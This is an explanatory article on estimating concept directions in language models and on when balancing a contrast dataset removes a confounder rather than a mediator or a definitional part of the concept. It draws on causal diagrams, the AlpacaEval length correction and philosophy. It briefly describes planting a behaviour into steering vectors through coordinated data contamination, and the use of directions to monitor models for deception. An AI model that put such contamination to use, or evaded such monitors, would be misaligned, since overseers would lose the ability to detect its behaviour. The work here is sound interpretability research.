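# Confound or part of the concept: overcontrol in datasets for concept directions

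## What is a concept direction, and what does balancing its dataset do?

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers use to detect or change one concept, such as lying, refusal or harmfulness. They find it by comparing the model's internal activations on two sets of texts, one that shows the concept and one that does not. Safety researchers use these directions to monitor for deception or harmful content, and to steer a model's behaviour without retraining it. The two sets nearly always differ in other ways too, and the direction picks up those differences along with the concept. For example, the texts in one set may be longer or come from another source. The usual advice is to balance the dataset so that the two sets match in these respects. This works well for differences that arose by accident, but it is much less clear that it works for differences that are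 part of the concept.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, has 36 layers. At each layer and token position, the model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called the activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To represent a whole text, researchers use the activation at one position or the average over many. Much of this research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that a model encodes a human concept as a direction in that space.

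The texts with and without the concept form a contrast dataset. Write μ₊ for the average activation over the texts with the concept and μ₋ for the average over the texts without it. The difference of means is

d = μ₊ − μ₋

*Selective Steering* (2026) calls this subtraction the most established way to build a steering vector. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a safety audit of models that handle both images and text, calls it the most common way to extract refusal directions.

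The vector d has two uses. Its dot product with the activation of a new text gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Adding it to activations while the model writes is known as steering:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. If d points the right way, the model's answers show more of the concept, and a negative α gives less of it.

A probe is another tool for the first job. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict the label. Its weights also form a direction, but often a different one from the difference of means. Suppose lying moves activations only along a first axis, where the readings are noisy, and a second axis carries only the same noise. A good probe subtracts the second axis from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction points partly along an axis that lying does not affect.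 Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that if a concept moves activations along a fixed direction and other factors are controlled, the difference of means estimates that direction, whereas a probe may find another that detects the concept better. Most of the difficulty is in controlling the other factors.

### What the difference of means contains

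A covariate is any measured feature of the texts other than the concept label: length, vocabulary, format, topic. A simple linear model shows how covariates get into d. Let each activation be a sum of contributions:

h = b + yc + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + ε

The label y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest, and c is the concept's vector. Each xⱼ is the value of one covariate, such as the number of words, and wⱼ is the vector added to the activation when that covariate rises by one unit. The term b is the same for all texts, and ε is a remainder that averages to zero in both classes.

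Now average over each class. The texts with the concept have the mean b + c plus each wⱼ times the average of xⱼ in that class. The texts without it have the mean b plus each wⱼ times the average of xⱼ in theirs. Subtracting the second from the first removes b and leaves

d = c + g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + …

where gⱼ is the class gap, the average of covariate j among texts with the concept minus its average among texts without. The difference of means is therefore the concept's vector plus every covariate's vector, each in proportion to how unevenly that covariate falls across the two classes. A covariate that moves activations a great deal does no harm if its gap is zero, and a large gap does no harm if the model's activations ignore the covariate.

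In an invented two-dimensional example, lying moves activations by (1, 0) and each extra word moves them by (0, 0.1). If the lies average 12 words and the true statements 20, the gap is −8 and d is (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees from the concept's vector. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is 0.78. A true statement eight words shorter than usual then gains 0.64 on the lie score, while a lie of the usual length gains 1. Steering along d would also make answers shorter.

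*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives the difference of means by regressing the activations on the concept label. The slope is the covariance of activation and label divided by the variance of the label. If a share p of the texts show the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so the slope is μ₊ − μ₋. Statisticians call the extra terms in d omitted-variable bias. When the label is the only regressor, the slope includes the effects of everything that varies with the label.

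Balancing means choosing, weighting or rewriting texts so that a covariate has the same distribution in both classes. Its gap is then zero, so its term drops out. Equal averages would be enough in the linear model, but equal distributions also guard against nonlinear effects, such as when activations change sharply with length for answers under five words and hardly at all above that. Neither kind of balance helps if the concept moves activations differently in short texts than in long ones, because then there is no single c, and d is an average over the lengths in the dataset.

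Experiments with deliberately corrupted data fit the formula well. Under the formula, mislabelling a fraction p of each class multiplies every gap by 1 − 2p, including the gap in the concept itself, so d gets shorter but keeps its direction. Adding texts that all share some second behaviour opens a new gap, and d turns towards that behaviour. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that coordinated contamination turned the difference of means away from the true vector and towards the planted behaviour, while random or mislabelled data had no such systematic effect.

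### Three ways to remove a covariate

The most direct way to balance a dataset is to select or reweight existing texts. A researcher who worries about length can discard long true statements and short lies until the two length distributions match, or keep everything and give the rare combinations more weight. Both methods reduce the effective amount of data. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured how many generated stories are needed to build a direction. Two directions built from separate samples of eight stories per class had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, although each separated new stories fairly well. With 128 stories per class, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. The number needed varies with the data. The direction in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reached 97 per cent of its final alignment with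 eight items. According to the same paper, if selection leaves one class far smaller than the other, noise in the small class dominates the estimate, and more so in models with longer activation vectors. Selection also cannot balance a feature on which the classes do not overlap, as when every refusal in a collection opens with an apology and no other answer does.

Rewriting solves this problem by producing the missing texts. Each text gets a twin that ideally differs only in the concept, so whatever the twins share cancels in the subtraction. *Compositional Unalignment* distinguishes estimators that use such twins from those that only pool the two classes. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that the pairing doesn't change the arithmetic, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the class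 means when all pairs count equally. The benefit comes from removing other differences between the classes, and a rewriter's habits will introduce new ones if, for example, a person or model always makes the dishonest version a little more florid.

Projection leaves the texts alone and edits the vector. The researcher estimates a direction for the covariate, scales it to a unit vector u, and subtracts from d its component along u:

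d′ = d − (u·d)u

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is a typical case. Its two groups of activations came from different places in a chain of reasoning and differed in number, so the subtraction left traces of the question's subject and difficulty. The remedy was to run the questions alone through the model, estimate question-specific directions from the resulting activations, and project them out. Because projection is linear, applying it to every activation before averaging gives the same vector as applying it once at the end. It takes little compute and needs no new texts of the main kind. But it removes everything along the projected-out directions, including any part of the concept's own vector that lies there, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports one projection that consistently weakened steering.

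### The contrast class is already a set of controls

The choice of texts without the concept determines much of what d contains, even before anyone measures a covariate. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. If "This film is wonderful" is contrasted with "This film is awful", both sentences pass a judgement, so judging cancels out and the direction runs from bad to good. If it is contrasted with "This film lasts two hours", which passes no judgement, the direction also captures judging. Both vectors could be labelled "positive sentiment", but the second would also respond to a harsh review.

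The largest collection of this kind, by Scherbakov and colleagues, covers 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety, each with a named opposite, which they call the antagonist. The concepts include honesty and reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a scoring system without doing the task, and its antagonist is the genuine pursuit of the goal. A person finalised a one- or two-sentence description of each contrast. Two language models then wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres. The resulting 2,072,000 stories cost about $500. For each pair of stories, the generator first wrote a common setup and then told it both ways, so the two stories share their characters and course of events. The vector for a concept and its antagonist is the difference of means between the two sides.

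Scherbakov and colleagues assign a direction to a pair of emotions rather than to a single one, and they use calm to explain why. A vector for calm measured against the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, mostly follows a general axis from negative to positive feeling. It also changes with the list of other emotions. Measuring calm against anxiety gives a narrower direction, because unrelated differences in mood no longer enter the comparison. The shared setup is meant to prevent the differences in topic and register that can arise between stories written independently.

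Balancing a dataset cannot hold everything fixed. A story about a cruel act and a story about a kind one use different words, whatever their setup. Scherbakov and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap and length ratio for every pair. The more similar the words on the two sides, the more slowly the vector settled as stories were added, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in all three models they tested. The vector for truthfulness against lying was among the slowest 5 per cent to settle. One explanation is that differences in vocabulary, where they exist, supply much of the easy signal. Another is that pairs with similar words are subtler concepts. The correlation fits both explanations, and it doesn't show whether the words are a confound in those vectors or part of the concept.

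The same collection also includes length as a concept in its own right, called verbosity against terseness. In one published example, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, towards terseness and asked it for help understanding a new office policy. Its whole answer was "I can't help with that." A single answer proves little, but it illustrates fairly well how a feature that looks like a nuisance for one concept can be connected to another.

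### A case where removal plainly helps

The usual advice worked in an experiment from October 2026. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering with concepts such as words related to fishing. They sorted the instructions into five topic clusters and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90 per cent of its examples from a single cluster. Their vector ran from the grand mean, the average of all the class means, to the mean of the target concept. A second language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low whenever any one is low.

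The vector scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 under the skew, a fall of 46 per cent. Under the skew, its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72 per cent of its squared length (the cosine squared) lay along that direction. When the researchers used the topic labels to compute the topic direction and projected it out, the score rose to 0.583. Their own method, which filters the vector without using topic labels, scored 0.543 under the same skew.

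This demonstration covered only ten concepts and had no error bars, so the slight lead of 0.583 over 0.565 may well be noise. The collapse and the recovery are much larger, and the linear model predicts both for a covariate with a large gap and a vector of its own. The topic clearly should be removed in this case, because the researchers planted the skew themselves. It was a collection artefact, a covariate tied to the label only by how the dataset was assembled.

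### Gaps that nobody planted

When a researcher finds a difference between the two sides of an ordinary contrast dataset, they have to guess what caused it. Suppose the lies in a dataset are shorter than the true answers. The lies may have come from a source that asked for one-line replies. Or liars may give fewer details because they have no real events to describe, in which case the lying itself made the answers shorter.

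Refusals share phrasing, since a model that declines a request tends to open with an apology or a statement that it cannot help. Its developers could have trained it to use other words, but it is hard to say what would remain of a refusal without any words that decline the request.

Harmful requests share vocabulary, much of it about weapons, poisons and break-ins. Some of that vocabulary reflects the choices of whoever wrote the test questions, and a history student may use the same words innocently. But a request for instructions to build a bomb is harmful partly because it is about a bomb, which the reader learns from the word "bomb".

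In the formula for d, all these cases look like the topic skew, because each appears as a gap multiplied by a vector, with no term for the gap's origin. The concept's vector c also depends on which covariates are listed, since it is whatever the label adds once those covariates are held fixed. If length is on the list, c becomes a direction for lying at equal length. That is an improvement if the length gap came from careless collection or from a confounder, a common cause of the label and the measured outcome. But if length is a mediator, a feature through which lying has part of its effect on the activations, holding it fixed removes part of what the direction was meant to capture. The same happens if the feature is part of what makes a text an instance of the concept, as phrasing may be for refusal. Adjusting for either kind of feature is overcontrol. The residual direction may still separate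 the two classes in the balanced dataset and still be called by the concept's name, while tracking something narrower or something else.

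## How does a causal diagram separate a confounder from a mediator?

A causal diagram shows where a gap came from, which the formula for d leaves out. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means a change in the first would directly change the second. The arrows never form a loop, since a loop would make a variable its own cause. Researchers draw the arrows based on what they know about how the data arose.

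Suppose two variables, X and Y, are connected only through a third, Z. In a chain, X → Z → Y, Z passes the effect of X on to Y and is a mediator. In a fork, X ← Z → Y, Z causes both X and Y and is a confounder. In the third arrangement, X → Z ← Y, X and Y both cause Z, which is a collider. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) explain in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* that X and Y vary together in a chain or a fork but become independent when an analyst holds Z fixed. When Z is a collider, X and Y start out independent, and holding Z fixed makes them vary together.

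Statisticians call this adjusting for Z. They can do it by adding Z to a regression, matching cases on Z, or keeping only cases with one value of Z. Balancing a contrast dataset is also a form of adjustment. Adjusting for Z removes the association between X and Y in both a fork and a chain. The analyst is right to remove it in the fork, where it was never an effect of X on Y, but in the chain it was the whole effect.

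In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) sort 17 small diagrams with one test, the backdoor criterion. A backdoor path is a route between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X, as in X ← Z → Y. A valid set of controls blocks every backdoor path and includes no variable through which X affects Y.

Interpretability researchers also use the word "mediator" for parts of a model. If switching off a neuron or removing a direction from the activations changes the model's behaviour, they say that the neuron or direction mediates the behaviour. Such a part lies between the text and the model's output, whereas length is a feature of the text and, when it is a mediator, lies between the concept and the activations.

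### What adjusting for a mediator removes

Let X affect Y both directly and through a mediator M. In the linear case,

M = aX + e₁

Y = bX + cM + e₂

Here a, b and c are plain numbers, not the vectors b and c in the formula for activations. The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for all other influences, which are unrelated to X and to each other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (b + ac)X + (ce₁ + e₂)

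The total effect of X on Y is b + ac, the change in Y when X rises by one unit and M changes in response. A regression of Y on X alone estimates this effect correctly because nothing in the last bracket depends on X. A regression of Y on both X and M recovers the second of the original equations, so its coefficient on X is b. This is the controlled direct effect, the change in Y when X rises by one unit while M stays at a set value. It leaves out the indirect effect, ac, and this omission is overcontrol bias if the researcher wanted the total effect.

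For example, suppose that lying shortens an answer by 8 words (a = −8), that each extra word lowers a probe's lie score by 0.1 (c = −0.1), and that lying also raises the score directly by 1 (b = 1). The total effect is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Comparing lies with true answers of the same length gives 1 and misses the 0.8 that comes through length. Similarly, for vectors, if length is the only covariate and lying causes the whole gap in length, the unbalanced difference of means captures the total effect of lying on the activations, while the length-balanced difference captures only the direct effect.

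Overcontrol can also make an effect look larger or reverse its sign. If each extra word raised the score by 0.1, the total effect would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, but the adjusted estimate would be 1, five times too large. At 0.15 per word, the total would be −0.2, so the adjusted estimate would have the wrong sign. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, show an effect being exaggerated in simulated data on education and breast cancer. Education reduces smoking, which lowers the risk of cancer, but it raises the risk by other routes. More educated women had a risk 2 percentage points higher in total, and 13 points higher after adjustment for smoking. A wider gap between lies and true answers after balancing is therefore not evidence that balancing was the right choice.

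A researcher can also overcontrol without adjusting for the mediator directly. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a consequence of the mediator partly adjusts for the mediator as well. For example, if length is the mediator, balancing the number of sentences also balances much of the length.

Adjusting for a mediator is a common mistake in medicine. Obesity causes diabetes and heart disease, which raise the risk of death, so a study that adjusts for these diseases underestimates the total risk from obesity. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* cites a review that judged that 34 of 97 studies may have over-adjusted in this way.

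Adjusting for a mediator can bias even an estimate of the direct effect if something else affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1991 American study in which smokers' babies died more often than non-smokers' babies overall, but less often among babies with a low birth weight. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, so when a non-smoker's baby is very small, another cause is more likely, and it may be more dangerous than smoking. In a linear model of the case, smoking raises mortality by 1 directly and by 1 through birth weight, for a total effect of 2. If the other causes of low weight directly raise mortality by 4, adjusting for weight gives an effect of −1 instead of the direct effect of 1.

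The same could happen with lies. Suppose that hard questions lead to shorter answers and also change the activations. Among short answers, many lies would be short because they are lies, while more of the true answers would be short because the question was hard. Matching lies and true answers on length would then leave the true answers with harder questions on average.

### One dataset, two diagrams

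Consider an invented dataset of 50 lies and 50 true answers. A probe gives every text a lie score, with these averages:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 3.0 (40 texts) | 2.4 (10 texts) |
| True answers | 1.6 (20 texts) | 1.0 (30 texts) |

So 80 per cent of the lies are short, compared with 40 per cent of the true answers. The average lie scores 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 2.88 and the average true answer scores 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.24, a raw gap of 1.64. The gap is 1.40 among short answers and also among long ones, so balancing for length gives 1.40 whatever mix of lengths the researcher chooses. Length accounts for the other 0.24, because short answers score 0.6 more than long ones and lies are short 40 percentage points more often (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24).

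One possible history is that the collection procedure set both the label and the length:

```
            source
           ↙      ↘
      lying        length
           ↘      ↙
         activations
```

Suppose a quiz asked for one-line replies and supplied 40 lies and 20 true answers, while interviews supplied 10 lies and 30 true answers, all long. Lying did not affect length, so if someone in an interview had lied instead of telling the truth, the answer would still have been long, and its score would have risen by 1.40. The remaining 0.24 is bias from the backdoor path lying ← source → length → activations. Balancing length is enough to block that path, although length is not itself a common cause of the label and the score.

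In the other history, lying makes the text shorter, and both reach the activations:

```
      lying ────→ length
           ↘      ↙
         activations
```

Now all 100 answers come from one source, which randomly assigned 50 people to lie about an event and 50 to describe it truthfully. The liars had less to tell, so 40 of them gave short answers, compared with 20 of the truthful people. If a truthful person had lied instead, the score would have risen by 1.40 directly and by another 0.24 on average because lying makes a short answer more likely. The total effect of lying is 1.64, and balancing the answers by length removes the part that comes from shorter answers.

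Detommaso, Brückner and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments*, write an association as the sum of a causal effect and a bias. For the total effect of lying on the score, the two diagrams divide the numbers as follows:

| | Total effect | Bias in the raw gap of 1.64 | Bias in the balanced gap of 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source sets label and length | 1.40 | +0.24 | 0 |
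| Lying shortens the text | 1.64 | 0 | −0.24 |

The counts and scores are the same in both histories, so any statistic computed from them is the same too. Collecting more texts in the same way would only measure the same four cells more precisely. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) makes the general point that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and that only conceptual grounds distinguish them.

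*Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, by Cintron and Thoemmes, discusses this problem in the three-variable mediation models that psychologists use. When all three variables are connected, there are six ways to draw the arrows without a loop, and none of them implies an independence that the data could contradict. For lies, we can rule out four of the six, because a model's activations cannot change a text that is already written. The arrow between lying and length could still point either way, and the two could also have a common cause.

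Both histories may be partly true. If lying itself raised the share of short answers by 15 percentage points and careless data collection raised it by another 25, then 0.09 of the 0.24 would be an effect of lying and the other 0.15 would be bias from the collection.

Facts from outside the table can distinguish the two histories. In the first, lies and true answers from the same source don't differ in length, and a researcher can check this if someone recorded the sources. In the second, a random draw decided who lied, so the source couldn't have influenced the label, and any difference in length beyond chance must be an effect of the instruction to lie.

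The strength of a variable's associations is a poor guide to its causal role. Hünermund and colleagues tested double machine learning, a method that selects controls automatically by how well they predict the treatment or the outcome. In simulations with 100 candidate variables, the method worked well when the relevant ones were confounders. When they were colliders, the method still selected them because they were strongly correlated with the treatment, and it lost its advantage over a cruder method. A researcher who balances the covariates with the largest class gaps follows a similar rule, so if lying strongly affects length, length will be among the first covariates they balance.

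### Bias depends on the effect wanted

In the second history, 1.40 underestimates the total effect but equals the controlled direct effect. Smit and colleagues note that overadjustment can only be judged against a specific target. The same adjustment can therefore be wrong in one study and right in another.

Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over pay discrimination. Some economists compare the wages of men and women who have the same education and occupation. Others object that discrimination may already have influenced who got the education and the job, so they compare average wages without adjustment. In the textbook's model, the adjusted gap measures discrimination in setting wages, while the unadjusted gap also includes discrimination in access to education and occupations and any differences in the two groups' preferences.

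For lies, the raw gap measures how much the score rises when somebody lies and the answer changes as it naturally would, while the balanced gap measures how much it rises when the answer's length is held fixed. Which is more useful depends on what the direction is for. Neither description fits a feature that is part of lying itself, because an arrow in the diagram stands for a cause, and a part of something is not its effect.

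### Filtering can create a gap

Colliders cause bias only when someone adjusts for them or selects cases by them. Chernozhukov and colleagues use film stars as an example, assuming that talent and friendliness are unrelated in the population and that each makes a person more likely to become famous. Among famous people the two are negatively related, because someone who became famous without being friendly probably had a lot of talent. In the textbook's linear version, the slope between friendliness and talent is zero in the whole population and −1/2 among people who are equally famous.

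A quality filter can do this to a contrast dataset. Suppose a researcher has 100 generated lies and 100 generated true answers, and half of each group contain hedges such as "as far as I remember". The researcher asks a second language model, the judge, to keep only clear examples of each class, and the judge's decisions depend partly on hedging. It keeps 45 of the 50 hedged lies but only 15 of the 50 plain ones. It also keeps 45 of the 50 plain true answers but only 15 of the 50 hedged ones. The dataset looks balanced because each class has 60 texts, but 75 per cent of the lies now contain hedges, compared with 25 per cent of the true answers. The filter has raised the class gap for hedging from zero to 0.5, so d now includes half of the hedging vector.

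In the diagram, lying and hedging both have arrows into a third variable, whether the judge keeps the text. Looking only at the kept texts amounts to adjusting for that variable. The researcher could correct for this by balancing hedging afterwards, but only if they knew hedging was the feature involved, and a judge may respond to many features that nobody has measured. A filter that rejects, say, garbled text at the same rate in both classes would not cause this problem, since the label has no influence on what it keeps.

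Selection can also happen before any adjustment. Records of soldiers and prisoners in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States showed men becoming shorter while nutrition improved. Chernozhukov and colleagues mention a possible explanation, that taller men may have had better opportunities in civilian life, so fewer of them appeared in the data. In this explanation, selection depends on a consequence of height, which is the outcome.

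Something similar happens if a researcher keeps only the texts on which the model behaved as expected, such as the harmful requests it refused, because the model's behaviour is a consequence of its activations. Cinelli and colleagues count adjusting for a consequence of the outcome among the bad controls. Such an adjustment generally distorts the size of an effect, although it cannot create an effect where there is none.

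### Length as a mediator of judged quality

The same problem arose in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compared chatbots on 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline model each answered every instruction, and a version of GPT-4 chose the better answer. A model's score was its win rate, the percentage of comparisons it was expected to win. The judge tended to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model's answers under different prompts with its ordinary answers, which score 50 per cent against themselves by definition. Telling the model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9 per cent, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3 per cent.

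The paper's diagram has one arrow from the model to the judge's preference and another route that runs through the length of the model's answers. This makes length a mediator, and the paper calls it an undesirable one. It also calls length a confounder, although in its diagram the model causes the length. The paper aims to estimate the controlled direct effect with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from which model answered, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long.

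After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent across the concise, ordinary and detailed versions. The correction also moved one older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places in the ranking. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for a real improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

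This suggests that much of the judge's preference for length was a nuisance, at least for predicting how people vote, but it doesn't show that all of it was. A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful that the shorter one omits, and the correction removes that advantage too. People on Chatbot Arena may also favour length for its own sake, in which case agreement with their votes is an imperfect test. Dubois and colleagues list the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption.

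They also tried to cheat their own method, and the result is a clear case of overcontrol. They cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent, but the simplest form of length correction raised it to 25.9 per cent. The regression had attributed the losses to length and removed that effect, even though the truncated answers were bad because so little of them was left. A penalty that kept the length coefficient small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

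*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) objected that users could still manipulate the corrected score. Requesting different lengths from a small Llama 3 model moved its corrected win rate between 23 and 29 per cent. The paper also argued that many questions have no well-defined right length, and proposed stating a length in the instruction and testing whether the model keeps to it.

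This proposal sets the length in advance instead of correcting for it afterwards. A researcher building a contrast dataset can do the same by asking for lies and true answers of, say, 15 words each. This avoids the errors of a badly fitted regression, but it still removes the indirect effect, because a liar who has to write 15 words can't give a shorter answer.

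## When is a feature part of the concept itself?

Having fourteen lines is part of what makes a poem a sonnet, not an effect of its being one. Philosophers call this relation constitution. If a poet cuts a sonnet to ten lines, it is no longer a sonnet. Lying, by contrast, may cause an answer to be short, but the answer's length is not part of what makes it a lie. A researcher can ask for lies of 15 words, and the answers will still be lies.

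A cause is separate from its effect and comes before it, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. The parts that constitute a whole exist at the same time as the whole. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, give the example of water. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom are a water molecule, rather than something that causes one to form later. Constitution is easy to confuse with causation because both can answer a "why" question. If someone asks why John is Catholic, "because his parents raised him as a Catholic" gives a cause, while "because he believes in the resurrection and goes to Mass" describes what his being Catholic consists in.

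A causal arrow from lying to length means that someone could change the length of an answer without changing whether it is a lie. An arrow from "sonnet" to "fourteen lines" would wrongly imply that someone could change the number of lines in a sonnet and still have a sonnet. A researcher can hold one part of a concept fixed and vary the whole, provided that other parts vary. For example, a poem with fourteen lines but no rhyme or metre is not a sonnet. But nobody can hold all the parts fixed and vary the whole, because if two poems match in everything that the definition of a sonnet mentions, either both are sonnets or neither is.

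This limits which features a researcher can balance together. A dataset of sonnets and other fourteen-line poems is balanced for line count, so its difference of means will mostly reflect rhyme and metre. If the researcher also balances rhyme and metre, and the definition mentions nothing else, no texts are left to compare. When the listed covariates include every part of the concept, the label adds nothing to the formula for d.

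### When a supposed effect is a part

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write about discrimination, which many researchers measure with causal diagrams. A standard example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. Within departments, the gap disappeared or slightly favoured women. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex directly to admission and another path through choice of department. Department is a mediator in this diagram, so an analyst who wants the direct effect of sex holds department fixed.

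Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the choice of department may not be an effect of sex at all, in the sense of "sex" that matters for discrimination. Their argument has four premises:

1. Causal diagrams assume modularity. Each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, and changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. Analysts need this assumption to split an effect into direct and indirect parts, because they have to imagine changing one path while the other keeps working.
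2. Modularity fails when a feature is part of a category. Suppose that all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a Saturday service at a temple. If Mass were only an effect of being Catholic, Catholicism would remain exactly what it is now, with all its other effects unchanged. That is hard to believe if Mass is part of Catholicism.
3. The categories that matter for discrimination consist partly of social patterns. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the trait has no wider social meaning. It would acquire one if schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and rejecting them would then be a different kind of wrong.
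4. For sex, these patterns include the career plans and choices of department that diagrams show as its effects.

The arrows from sex to these features therefore violate modularity. An analyst who asks how admissions would look if men and women chose departments at equal rates is describing a world where sex has a different social meaning, so the answer may provide little information about discrimination in the actual world.

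The second premise is conditional, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say in a footnote about papal infallibility. They claim that modularity fails if this doctrine is part of Catholicism, without insisting that it is, and they leave open how to decide such questions. The fourth premise is easier to dispute. One could agree that sex has a social meaning and still deny that the choice between history and mathematics at one university is part of that meaning.

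Exceptions do not settle the dispute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also give the example of Clara, who calls herself a Catholic although she rejects the Pope and has not been to Mass since she was six. They accept that individuals can lack a feature in this way, but their claim is about the category, and the Pope remains part of Catholicism even though Clara rejects him.

The argument applies only partly to texts. If all Catholics stopped going to Mass, Catholicism would change, but a researcher who rewrites 200 lies does not change what lying is. Still, a feature that looks like an effect of a concept may be part of it, and a few examples without the feature do not prove otherwise.

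### Separating the parts, or changing only the signal

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree that race is not a single fixed trait, but they think researchers can still study its effects. They treat race as a bundle of elements and estimate the effects of particular ones. One kind of study exposes people to a racial cue, and another compares members of the same group who differ in some element that could be changed. This avoids the faulty arrow because the diagram includes the elements of race but not race itself. A researcher could treat sonnets the same way, measuring how activations respond to line count, rhyme and metre, separately and in combination, without trying to estimate a further effect of being a sonnet.

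Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, also defends causal tests, but he objects that the bundle comes with no account of which elements belong in it. He adds that some things researchers vary are not elements of race. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs under names that Americans tend to associate with Black or white people, and counted the replies. They left out Maurice and Jerome, disproportionately African-American names, because survey respondents did not recognise them as such, and a name was useful only if employers could infer something about race from it.

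Weinberger calls such a feature a signal. The experimenter gives it the value it would have if the applicant were of another race, without changing the applicant's race. Similarly, a dealer could list a genuine painting as a forgery to test whether authenticity raises its price. The test works even though the catalogue listing is not what makes a painting authentic.

This is Weinberger's answer to Kohler-Hausmann (2019), who argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong. She imagined a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Someone who studied only the effect of capes on pedestrians would miss the social hierarchy. Weinberger replies that lending a commoner a cape and a stick is still a good test of whether people on that pavement treat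 Royals differently.

I think of a poem's title as the nearest equivalent in a contrast dataset.

An editor can delete the title "Sonnet 18" and the poem stays a sonnet, because the title only signals the form. Cutting four lines would remove part of what makes it a sonnet. Weinberger's defence works for signals, but it doesn't settle which features are signals and which are parts. He grants that whether something counts as a signal for race is not purely a causal question, since it also depends on sociology and on what makes discrimination wrong. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* more cautiously recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often fail for race.

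### Four kinds of covariate

For a contrast dataset, it helps to ask two things about a covariate: whether changing it would change the label, and how the gap between the classes arose. The answers give four kinds:

| Kind | Example | If the feature changes | Why the gap exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection artefact | Two exclamation marks that someone added mostly to one class | The label stays | The way the dataset was put together |
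| Effect of the concept | Roses in love poems | The label nearly always stays | Writers on this subject choose the feature |
| Context-dependent feature | "Not" in a contradiction | The label changes in some texts | The feature helps to produce the label together with other words |
| Definitional part | Fourteen lines in a sonnet | The label changes in every text | The definition requires the feature |

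An effect of the concept is a mediator if it also changes the activations. A feature that a confounder links to the label is grouped here with collection artefacts, because the concept neither causes nor contains it. Definitional parts and context-dependent features are both constitutive, meaning that they help make something an instance of the concept. A definitional part does this in every instance, as having fourteen lines does for sonnets, while a context-dependent feature does it only in some, as the word "not" does for contradictions.

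The sonnet fits its row fairly well, but roses are harder to classify. They are not a definitional part of a love poem, because it remains a love poem if lilies replace them, and adding a rose to a poem about a shipwreck does not make it a love poem. This doesn't show whether roses are an effect or an artefact. The gap is an effect if poets use roses because they are writing about love, but some or all of it is an artefact if the love poems came from a book of verses for florists. In a four-line poem about leaving a rose on someone's doorstep, however, the rose may be the only sign of love, and if an invoice replaces it, the poem is no longer a love poem.

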